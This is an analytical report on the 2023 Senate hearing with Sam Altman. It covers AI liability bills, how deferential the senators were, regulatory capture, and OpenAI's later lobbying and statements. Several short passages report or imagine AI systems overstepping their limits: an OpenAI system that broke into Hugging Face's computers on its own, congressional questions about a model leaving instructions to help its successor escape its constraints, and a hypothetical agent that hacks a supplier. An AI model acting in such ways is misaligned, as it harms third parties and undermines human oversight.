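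Marcus's argument is stronger on the other gaps. Walters was the victim of an invented accusation, the harm Marcus had described to the senators, and got nothing. None of these cases dealt with large-scale misinformation. The evidence supports Hawley when a product injures an identifiable person, particularly a child, but it supports Marcus when a product misleads many people slightly.

### Bills that would create a right to sue

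Hawley returned to his original proposal in September 2025, this time with Durbin. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. Hawley asked why a parent could sue over a defective toy car but not over AI, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Unlike the 2023 bill, the act includes a federal right of action. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

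According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a plaintiff could win by showing that the developer had a reasonable alternative design or that its design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill doesn't define. In some circumstances a court could infer a defect, which would help a plaintiff who can prove what a model did but can't find out why.

The bill also partly addresses Durbin's worry about AI from abroad. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before deploying its system there. The bill would apply to harm from before it became law, which Barnes & Thornburg thought could raise questions of fairness. Congress has not passed it.

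Republicans disagree about how liable AI developers should be. Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026 would impose a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). But that same month, the White House recommended that Congress avoid open-ended liability and not hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools, according to The Fulcrum's summary.

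By autumn the debate had shifted towards AI agents, programs that take actions for a user. In October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In November the three House sponsors of the SAFE AI Act outlined it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues called this an ambitious liability regime.

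Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to read its prices. The shop didn't ask it to do this, and the supplier hadn't agreed to anything. Under existing law, the shop and the agent's developer could blame each other. The clause would make the developer pay, which is best placed to change the model.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the clause would not obviously help Garcia, because her son was a user, not a third party. It would not cover Hirono's example of election fraud either, because the user intends the fraud. The professor might have a claim if a false answer counts as an action, which would depend on the bill's definitions. The draft's sponsors propose lawsuits alongside a new regulator, whereas Hawley had offered them in place of one.

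## How deferential the senators were, and why

The senators were warm toward the witnesses, though their warmth varied a good deal with the senator, the subject and the witness. Hawley made one of the few threats of the morning when he asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Axios (2023) noted that day that technology executives usually faced a "combative grilling" from both parties, but senators welcomed Altman as an entrepreneur who was keeping the country competitive. Their warmth worried several AI researchers, because the same senators were deciding whether and how to regulate his company.

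### Thirteen senators

All thirteen senators who took part spoke to Altman directly. The table lists each senator's friendliest and toughest moments from the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record.

| Senator | Friendliest moment | Toughest moment |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about future risks | Said companies would "run circles" around a weak agency |
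| Hawley | Welcomed a fellow Missourian | Asked why Congress shouldn't let people sue him |
| Durbin | Called it historic that companies would "plead with us to regulate them" | Said he did not want to give another new industry a free pass |
| Blackburn | Was glad OpenAI would not train on consumer data | Asked him to promise to get artists' consent |
| Klobuchar | None to speak of | Told him newspapers needed payment for their work and "not have it stolen" |
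| Graham | Told him he was "on the right track" | Asked whether people harmed by his product could sue |
| Coons | Appreciated his testimony on safety | Brought him back to a question he had not answered |
| Kennedy | Asked if he would be qualified to administer the new rules | Asked if he made a lot of money |
| Hirono | Agreed with him about the dangers of AGI | Said labels on images did not need a licensing scheme |
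| Padilla | Called his answer on languages "very good" | Feared that AI would repeat social media's neglect of other languages |
| Ossoff | Offered his advice on children "humbly" | Warned that senators would "look very harshly" on products that harm children |
| Booker | Found his values "so compelling" | Doubted that AI would spread opportunity if a few companies controlled it |
| Welch | Said he had enjoyed every minute of the hearing | Told him to "get to the perils issue" |

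Booker was the warmest. He called Altman "Sam" six times, which no other senator did, and used surnames for the other two witnesses. He also called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and invited him to explain why OpenAI had started as a non-profit.

After Altman made his three proposals, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and people laughed. Kennedy then asked whether anybody else was qualified, and Altman offered to send him recommendations. The first question may have been partly a joke, but Altman answered the second seriously, and nobody remarked that the head of a company had just offered to suggest who should regulate it. When Kennedy asked about money, Altman said that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, but did not ask whether he could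 profit from the company's success in some other way.

Just before closing the hearing, Blumenthal complained about industries that tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules", and turn out to dislike every rule. By contrast, he sensed "a willingness to participate here that is genuine and authentic". He could not have known whether it was genuine, because Congress had not yet written a rule that OpenAI could object to.

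Another of Blumenthal's compliments was probably weaker than people thought. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) quoted him as wanting to protect "responsible good guys such as our representative in this industry", which sounds like praise for Altman. The official record has "such as are represented in this industry", which could mean any well-behaved AI company.

The senators' reactions when Altman failed to answer are a better measure of their deference than their compliments. When he did not make the promise Blackburn wanted, she moved on to the Copyright Office. Coons said the "fundamental question" was how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. Altman replied that a model has to meet "a bar of safety" and described the months of work on GPT-4, but he didn't say where the bar was, and Coons moved on to Montgomery. Both senators were running out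 of time, but they could have followed up in the questions for the record, and neither sent Altman any.

### Jobs and Altman's "worst fear"

Senators nearly missed Altman's answer to the most serious question of the day. Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal added, calling that his own biggest nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern about jobs.

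Altman had written the sentence in a 2015 blog post about the possible end of the human race, not about unemployment, but he did not correct Blumenthal. Instead, he said the effect on jobs would be significant but very hard to predict. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said it did tasks rather than whole jobs. It would "entirely automate away some jobs", he said, and create others that OpenAI believed would be much better. He said limiting the harm would take a partnership with industry, but "mostly action by government".

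Blumenthal asked the other witnesses the same questions. Montgomery expected AI to change every job, and said IBM had pledged to train 30 million people in new skills by 2030. Marcus was more pessimistic. He said new technology had always brought new jobs, but this time might be different, and AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human work. He did not know whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

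Marcus then told Blumenthal that he did not think Altman's worst fear was employment, though he wasn't sure he was allowed to say so. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", Marcus said, "and I think it's germane to find out."

Blumenthal asked whether Altman cared to respond. Altman first returned to jobs, saying he was more optimistic than Marcus. He then said his worst fear was that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and said he hoped other companies would follow the example OpenAI and IBM had set by coming.

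Newspapers quoted Altman's answer widely, but it is vague. "Significant harm to the world" could mean a wave of fraud or the death of everyone on Earth, and no senator asked which he meant. He was willing to be specific, and two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Blumenthal had made the question easier by suggesting his own answer, and another witness, not a senator, asked it again.

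The hearing did not go much further on jobs. Ravit Dotan, who led an AI ethics laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh, agreed with Altman that better jobs would eventually come, but told CNBC (2023) that senators should have asked what he would do for people who lost theirs in the meantime. Near the end of the hearing, Hawley told Montgomery that IBM was potentially laying off 7,800 people because of AI. IBM's chief executive had actually said that AI could replace roughly that many back-office jobs over five years, and that the company would slow or suspend hiring for them. Hawley moved straight on to the pause letter, and Montgomery never addressed the figure.

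### Tougher questions, and who got them

Some of the questioning was polite but persistent. When Ossoff asked what a national privacy law should do, Altman said this was "very far out of my area of expertise". "I'd still like you to weigh in," Ossoff said. Altman then suggested that people should be able to stop companies like his from using their data. Ossoff asked how that would work for information that companies collect from the open web, and Altman explained that he had only meant what people type into ChatGPT, which was much narrower than his first answer had sounded.

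Blackburn was brisker, cutting in when Altman started to talk about artists in general to ask how he would pay them. When Altman said OpenAI did not "see that yet", meaning a reason to pause, Hawley asked, "You don't see what yet?" He also asked whether Altman was comfortable with everything existing models might do. Altman apologised and said he had only meant that he saw no reason not to train the next model.

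Senators were harder on Montgomery than on Altman. In the official record, her replies to Graham break off mid-sentence seven times, mostly while trying to explain why IBM did not want a new agency. Kennedy responded to her proposals with "Governance by whom?", "Which rules?" and "Such as?", but asked Altman only to send him more information.

But Graham interrupted everyone. Altman's replies to him break off five times, usually after Altman had already agreed, so Altman lost little. Montgomery's answers to Kennedy were hard to follow, while Altman gave him a numbered list. The senators were also courteous to IBM at other times. Durbin said both companies had come to "plead" for regulation, and he seemed especially impressed that a firm as large as IBM would do so.

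The senators were also friendly to Marcus, who represented no large company. He contributed to Altman's warm reception by telling Blumenthal that, sitting beside Altman, he found his sincerity about his fears "very apparent physically". This suggests the senators were rewarding agreement and plain speech, and Altman offered more of both than Montgomery did.

### Zuckerberg in 2018 and Chew in 2023

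Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* quotes two journalists who covered the hearing and compared Altman's reception with that of earlier technology executives. Cristiano Lima of the Washington Post found the hearing "much less combative" than the first hearings of Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Jeff Bezos and Jack Dorsey, and Issie Lapowsky called the difference from the reception of social media executives "night and day".

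Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, first testified in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Several of the senators who were pleasant to Altman also questioned Zuckerberg. Durbin asked him which hotel he had stayed in the night before and, when he declined to answer, said that this was what privacy was about. Kennedy told him, "Your user agreement sucks," and Blumenthal said he had seen Facebook's "apology tours" before.

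Even so, some of what people found remarkable in 2023 had already happened in 2018. Graham asked Zuckerberg whether he would send the senators some proposed regulations, and Zuckerberg said yes. MediaWell contrasted the tense atmosphere of that hearing with Altman's "more conciliatory welcome", but pointed out that Zuckerberg had also called for more regulation. At the 2023 hearing, Durbin said he couldn't recall companies asking for rules, but he was wrong. Coons mentioned later the same morning that industry had been asking Congress to regulate data privacy.

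Congress had clearly not become gentler with technology companies in general. On 23 March 2023, less than eight weeks before Altman testified, the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, for about five hours. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, told him at the start that his platform should be banned. Members of both parties demanded yes-or-no answers and talked over his explanations. His plan to spend $1.5 billion on keeping American users' data under American control won him very little goodwill. However, TikTok's Chinese owner made his position much worse than Altman's, and he was facing a House committee rather than a Senate one.

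### Why Altman was different

Fung thought the difference arose because Altman asked for regulation early and persuaded the senators that he meant it. Lindsay Gorman, a former White House adviser, told VentureBeat that OpenAI and IBM had shown an unusual willingness "to play ball". Durbin and Blumenthal both gave this willingness as a reason for their praise, so it must be part of the explanation. But Zuckerberg had also said he would accept regulation, so it can't be the whole explanation.

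Altman next appeared before the Senate in May 2025, at the Commerce Committee, and this time argued against rules that might slow American companies down. The senators were still "largely friendly and deferential", according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025). Klobuchar asked about AI inventing answers and seemed satisfied when Altman said that "users are smart". Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware questioned him lightly about OpenAI's plan to restructure its business, and he thanked her for the chance to explain it.

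Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the 2023 hearing, wanted rules for AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing where Altman testified in May 2025, wanted light regulation and was worried about China. Altman broadly agreed with the senators in charge both times, which explains his reception better than his request for regulation does.

Altman had also worked hard to meet legislators. By June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January he had previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast. In early May he talked about regulation and China with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader.

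On the eve of the hearing, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner at the Capitol for about 60 of their House colleagues. Altman answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours. He had it write a bill to name a post office after Lieu and then a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who co-chaired the House's AI caucus, said afterward that Altman was "so forthcoming" and that there was nothing menacing about him, Axios reported.

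The guests at this dinner were members of the House, not the senators who questioned Altman the next morning, though people often cite it to explain the senators' deference. Altman did dine with more than a dozen senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, at a steakhouse, but on the evening after he testified.

Smaller private meetings are a better explanation. Blumenthal and Booker, who praised Altman's character most, both mentioned earlier conversations with him when they did so. But private meetings did not guarantee a warm reception. Blumenthal also thanked IBM for meeting senators privately, yet Graham was not warm toward Montgomery.

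The senators were also there to learn. Hawley said his questions were an attempt "to get my head around" what language models could do. Kennedy's first hypothesis was that many members of Congress did not understand AI. A week before the hearing, Goba (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* that Speaker Kevin McCarthy had told Semafor he would continue briefings for House members "to make sure we educate everybody". It is hard to cross-examine a witness while he is explaining the subject to you, especially when he knows far more about it than you or your colleagues do.

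### Critics and defenders of the tone

Several researchers thought the senators were learning about AI from an interested party without treating him as one. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told CNBC that suggesting Altman should run an agency was "not an accountability posture". Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, likened the praise to "celebrity worship". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said it was very bad that Altman could put on a "magic show" for the people who would regulate him. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that Altman was "not only an expert, he's a stakeholder".

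West also objected to what Altman was saying. In comments on the AI Now Institute's website, she found it ironic that people rapidly selling a technology were adopting "a posture about the concern of harms" from it. She wanted limits on police use of AI and on the use of biometric data, such as face scans, neither of which Altman had proposed.

Hawley shared some of this wariness. He told the Times in June that Altman "does seem different", but said he did not want to be "too laudatory of his company just yet".

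Others thought the tone was productive. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* acknowledged that some people found the hearing almost too friendly, but saw a genuine wish to understand the technology and develop standards for it. Newman, in *OpenAI CEO Sets a Different Tone*, credited Altman with humility and a willingness to admit what he didn't know. Blumenthal said he was used to witnesses with talking points, whereas Altman was "having a conversation".

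This argument has some merit. Altman volunteered that the licence he proposed was not meant for existing models, and he would not rule out advertising. An executive under attack might well have read out a statement written by his lawyers. But a senator can be courteous without dropping a question, as Ossoff showed. The problem with the "worst fear" exchange was that Blumenthal didn't follow up, which he could have done just as politely.

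Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was more concerned that Congress had heard from the companies so early. She said it could have listened to everyone else first and "asked them last". That seems a stronger complaint than the one about manners, because the first people to explain a subject strongly influence which questions seem important. Blumenthal and Hawley did widen the range of witnesses quickly, hearing in July from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent academic researchers, alongside the head of Anthropic. By then, though, Congress was already debating an agency and licences.

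### Before and after an incident

Fung also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet suffered any high-profile mishaps when the hearing took place, which is nearly right. On 20 March 2023 a software fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and had exposed payment details of about 1% of subscribers. At the end of March, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for four weeks. No senator mentioned either episode, even when Blumenthal asked Altman what he did to protect privacy. Neither had angered American voters much, unlike the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

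Axios wrote on the day of the hearing that legislators might change their tone, as they had with Zuckerberg, once the effects of AI became clearer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had, on its own, broken into the computers of Hugging Face, where Mitchell had worked in 2023. Hawley opened an investigation in September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes his letter to Altman, which demanded details of this and other cases of "AI models going rogue". The same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, told Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report.

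House Democrats had sent OpenAI 23 questions in August, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who had hosted the dinner in 2023, could arrange that.

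## Whether the companies' later conduct matched their testimony

In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval first would be "disastrous". By the end of November 2026 he was asking for limits on AI again. IBM's position changed much less. Montgomery told Durbin that precision regulation was "not a new position", and the company still argues for it, although it now wants impact assessments to be voluntary.

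### How a company can gain from regulation

Companies usually oppose rules because rules cost them money. But a company may benefit from a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company.

The simplest case is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much a company sells. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in staff, tests and lawyers. A company with $2 billion in revenue spends 1% of it on the licence. A start-up with $25 million would have to spend 80%, and will probably close. The large company comes out ahead if

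profit from customers it takes over > its own cost of compliance.

Suppose ten such start-ups close and the large company gains a fifth of their combined $250 million in sales. If it keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar, it earns $30 million and is $10 million better off after paying for the licence. If it gains only a tenth of the sales, it earns $15 million and is $5 million worse off than it would be without the rule. So a licence helps a large company only if small rivals also have to pay for it and enough of their customers switch to the large company.

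A company can also gain by helping to write the standards. If the law requires what the company already does, it pays almost nothing extra to comply, while its rivals have to change. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI wanted to "build on" the standards it had developed for GPT-4. That was natural, since hardly anyone else had such standards, but it would also have benefited OpenAI.

Regulation can also build public trust, which Montgomery called IBM's "license to operate". A hospital that is nervous about AI may be more willing to buy a system that a regulator has checked. A company can earn some of this trust just by asking for rules, even if Congress never passes any.

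None of this makes a rule bad. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans closed their competitors for a day. Anyone judging such a ban has to look at its effect on drinkers, which they can't infer from the bootleggers' motives.

### The warnings at the hearing

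Several people at the hearing raised these dangers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Marcus told Welch that Congress might create something like greenwashing, in which "nothing really happens" except that the regulatory burden keeps small companies out. He also warned Booker about "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies would shape what people believe, using data nobody else could see.

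Hawley objected to agencies in general. He said they "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the country's history for 100 years. Booker, asking Altman about companies with the power to influence Washington, said a Twinkie costs less than an apple because the government "tips the scales to pick winners and losers". Blumenthal wanted rules but worried that they could "enable the big guys to get bigger".

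Altman answered that "the regulatory pressure should be on us", along with Google and the few others in the lead. He told Booker that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors". This deals well with the problem of fixed costs for start-ups below the licensing threshold, which would not have to pay for a licence. It works less well for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival.

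It doesn't answer Hawley. An agency that licensed only frontier models might regulate five or six companies. It would depend on them for information and probably hire from them, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Altman saw an advantage in having few companies to watch, but a small group can also more easily agree on what to ask the regulator for.

The dispute over fixed costs resurfaced in November 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed laws for the leading AI laboratories, including independent audits and a government power to block training. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture". He said large laboratories could absorb the costs but the plan would not work for the many small custom models inside businesses (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). His objection is strong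 if a law covers businesses that adapt small models for their own staff, but much weaker if it covers only the leading laboratories.

In an August 2026 interview, Altman himself warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

### What researchers have found about capture

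Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues studied the problem in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what would count as regulatory capture in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen of the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the issues that policymakers discuss in the first place. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine brought up companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned status, which can lead officials to defer to people they admire. (Anyone who has read Booker's exchanges with Altman will recognise that last one.)

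The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Sacks described a different danger: rules so burdensome that only very large companies could follow them. Seventeen interviews can't establish how much companies influenced any law, but they are useful for deciding where to look for that influence.

In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (2024), Shaleen Khanal, Hongzhou Zhang and Araz Taeihagh applied a framework from the political scientist John Kingdon to generative AI. Kingdon argued that policy changes when people recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Khanal and colleagues added technology as a fourth element and concluded that the largest technology companies now influence all four at once, mainly for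 their own benefit. Their paper interprets events and does not measure influence, so someone with a kinder view of the companies could read some of the same events differently.

Still, the framework fits the hearing fairly well. Altman described the danger, proposed the remedy, and spent months getting to know the people who would decide on it. If Khanal and colleagues are right, a company can start to capture an agency before the agency exists.

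### OpenAI on licensing, 2023 to 2026

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. He thought the draft went too far, especially in what it might class as high-risk. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Altman's objection to the European draft didn't flatly contradict his testimony. He had asked for licences for future models, while the draft would apply sooner and put duties on products OpenAI was already selling. But the draft was milder than a licence in one respect, because it didn't require a company to get permission before releasing a model like GPT-4.

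In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. He had obtained documents from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules, including a seven-page paper OpenAI sent in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and objected to an amendment that might have put ChatGPT-like systems in that category. The European Parliament's later draft did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. OpenAI said it had given its views at the request of European policymakers and that it supported the act's goals.

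OpenAI's lobbying took place eight months before the hearing, so Altman did not break his word. But when Graham asked him about licences, he said "We've been calling for this", and the senators would have benefited from also knowing what OpenAI had lobbied for.

In May 2024, a year after the hearing, Altman said on the *All-In* podcast that he still favoured an international agency to test the most powerful systems. He preferred that to detailed legislation because he expected any rules written into law to be wrong within a year.

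The first serious test came that summer with a California bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train, which probably included nothing then on the market. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The bill included the independent audits that Altman had recommended to Kennedy and was aimed at future models, as he had wanted, but it did not require a licence.

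OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. He said rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision of the bill in his letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

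Kwon's preference for federal law fits Altman's testimony, since Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency. But Congress wasn't close to creating one. The main federal safety bill OpenAI had endorsed that summer would have made the government's AI Safety Institute permanent, and the institute tested models only when companies agreed.

In March 2025, OpenAI moved further from its 2023 proposal for government licensing. Responding to the Trump administration's request for ideas on a national AI plan, its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that took part would be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models.

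At the TED conference in April 2025, the interviewer, Chris Anderson, reminded Altman of what he had told the Senate. Altman said he had since learned more about how government works and no longer thought a licensing agency was quite the right proposal. He still wanted outsiders to test very advanced models for safety, and suggested that the companies might set up the framework themselves.

Altman made the "disastrous" remark on 8 May 2025, in answer to a leading question from Ted Cruz about a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval like Europe's. Altman may have opposed such a system while still favouring licences for a few frontier models, but he did not mention that exception. Tech Policy Press called the session a notable shift in posture for executives such as Altman who had embraced regulation two years earlier.

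OpenAI also increased its federal lobbying spending from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, acting personally and not for the company, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reports that Altman was still urging Congress in June 2026 to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. But when Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, Altman agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that all four of the biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea by the end of the day. On 29 September, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

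Altman and Brockman set out their new position on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with the limits changing over time. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. This second condition is close to the licence Altman proposed in 2023, but a big difference is who would enforce it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described a plan for laboratories to agree on limits. On the same day, Amodei wrote that the only way to make everyone comply was "to mandate it in law".

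The two men suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a number for how badly a model predicts text. A model that is on average as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely words has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Developers can forecast the score fairly well before a large training run, which would make it a more practical threshold than most tests of capability. But it measures general ability, and would not reveal whether a model had learned to make a virus. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, considered the whole statement "a fancy way" of saying there are no limits. (He did at least find it brief.)

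### Other statements under oath

Altman told the senators several other things that can now be checked against later events. Most of these statements described plans that he later changed, which is different from saying something false.

| What Altman told the senators | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "We are governed by a nonprofit" | The non-profit still appoints the company's board, but its board failed to remove Altman in November 2023 | True at the time; the control proved weak |
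| "I have no equity in OpenAI" | He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had an indirect interest | Left out a relevant fact |
| He "wouldn't say never" to advertising | OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 | A plan that changed, as he had said it might |
| OpenAI was not trying to get people to use ChatGPT more | By October 2025 it had an internal target for more daily users | True or not in 2023, no longer true |
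| OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to for six months | It announced in May 2024 that it had begun training its next frontier model; GPT-5 came out in August 2025 | Not shown to be false |
| OpenAI waited more than six months to deploy GPT-4 after training it | Microsoft tested an early version in its Bing search engine in 2022 | True of OpenAI's own products only |
| OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230 | It reportedly raised the law as a defence in 2025 | A position that changed |

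OpenAI says that the advertisements help pay for free access, that they don't affect ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers can't see people's conversations. The New York Times reported that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of 2025.

The statement about GPT-5 is harder to check because a model's name can change during development. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that a training run in mid-2023 also tested a design for the model OpenAI then expected to call GPT-5. If so, work on it began sooner than the senators would have guessed. But a test run is not the final model, and OpenAI eventually released that project as GPT-4.5.

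When Hawley asked whether to pause AI development, Altman offered OpenAI's six-month wait before releasing GPT-4 as evidence of caution. OpenAI did wait that long, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and OpenAI released it in March 2023. But Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, confirmed to The New York Times in 2024 that it had tried an early version on some Bing users in India in 2022. Altman should have mentioned that test in his answer.

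### Who controls OpenAI

Booker admired OpenAI's origins as a non-profit and its cap on what investors could earn. Six months after the hearing, the non-profit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, with most of the board replaced. Altman testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *'Are you completely trustworthy?'*).

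OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 that removed the cap on profits. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors but held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued to undo the change. OPB's *Openai's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported Musk's argument that the company had sidelined the non-profit.

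OpenAI denied it, saying that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit structure and sued only after he failed to gain control, as Gold and colleagues reported from the trial. In his defence, Altman said he hoped that as OpenAI did well, "the nonprofit will do even better", according to DW.

However, Altman had described the non-profit's control to the senators, and more money does not give it more control. His statement was accurate in May 2023, but how much it should have reassured them depended on whether the board could overrule him, which it failed to do the only time it tried.

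### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

This answer to Kennedy has caused Altman the most trouble. He did not mention his interest in a Y Combinator fund that had invested in OpenAI.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman in a California court on 12 May 2026 of not disclosing the indirect interest to the Senate, according to AIChief. Altman confirmed the interest, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* noted that he has repeatedly denied holding a direct stake. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

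Altman has a reasonable technical defence, because someone who owns part of a fund does not personally own the shares it holds. Most people with a pension would struggle to name the companies it invests in. OpenAI also disclosed the interest on its website before the end of 2023, so the company did not keep it secret for long.

But Altman had run Y Combinator, and he surely knew it had invested in the company he co-founded. Kennedy wanted to know whether Altman stood to profit from OpenAI, and he did, a little, through an old fund. Kennedy replied "Really?" and "That's interesting", which gave Altman two chances to say so. A prosecutor would probably find it very hard to prove that he lied. His answer was still misleading, and it helped him, because senators were more inclined to trust a man who seemed to have nothing to gain.

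### Marcus thinks again

Marcus had told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting beside him. But he was already cautious about the company that morning, and warned Booker that other people can buy a firm like OpenAI "and do what they like" with it.

By August 2024 Marcus had changed his mind about Altman as well. In an article for The Guardian, he called Altman's answer about equity a warning sign. He wrote that if Altman's indirect stake were, for example, 0.1% of OpenAI, it would be worth nearly $100 million. He also contrasted Altman's public support for regulation with OpenAI's lobbying. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, published the next month, he concluded that he, the Senate and the American public had probably been played.

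Marcus had more evidence by then, including the European documents, the board's complaints and OpenAI's letter on SB 1047. He had also long criticised OpenAI's methods, so it must have been uncomfortable to look back on having vouched for Altman on television. His "probably" seems about right for Altman's answer about equity but a little strong for his licensing proposal.

### Insincerity, a change of mind or a change in politics

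OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 arguing for fewer binding rules, which would have helped small companies too. That counts against the simplest theory of capture, that Altman wanted licensing to shut out competitors. If he had, he would have kept asking for it as competition grew. OpenAI's conduct does fit the view of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues, since those experts mostly expected companies to seek weak regulation.

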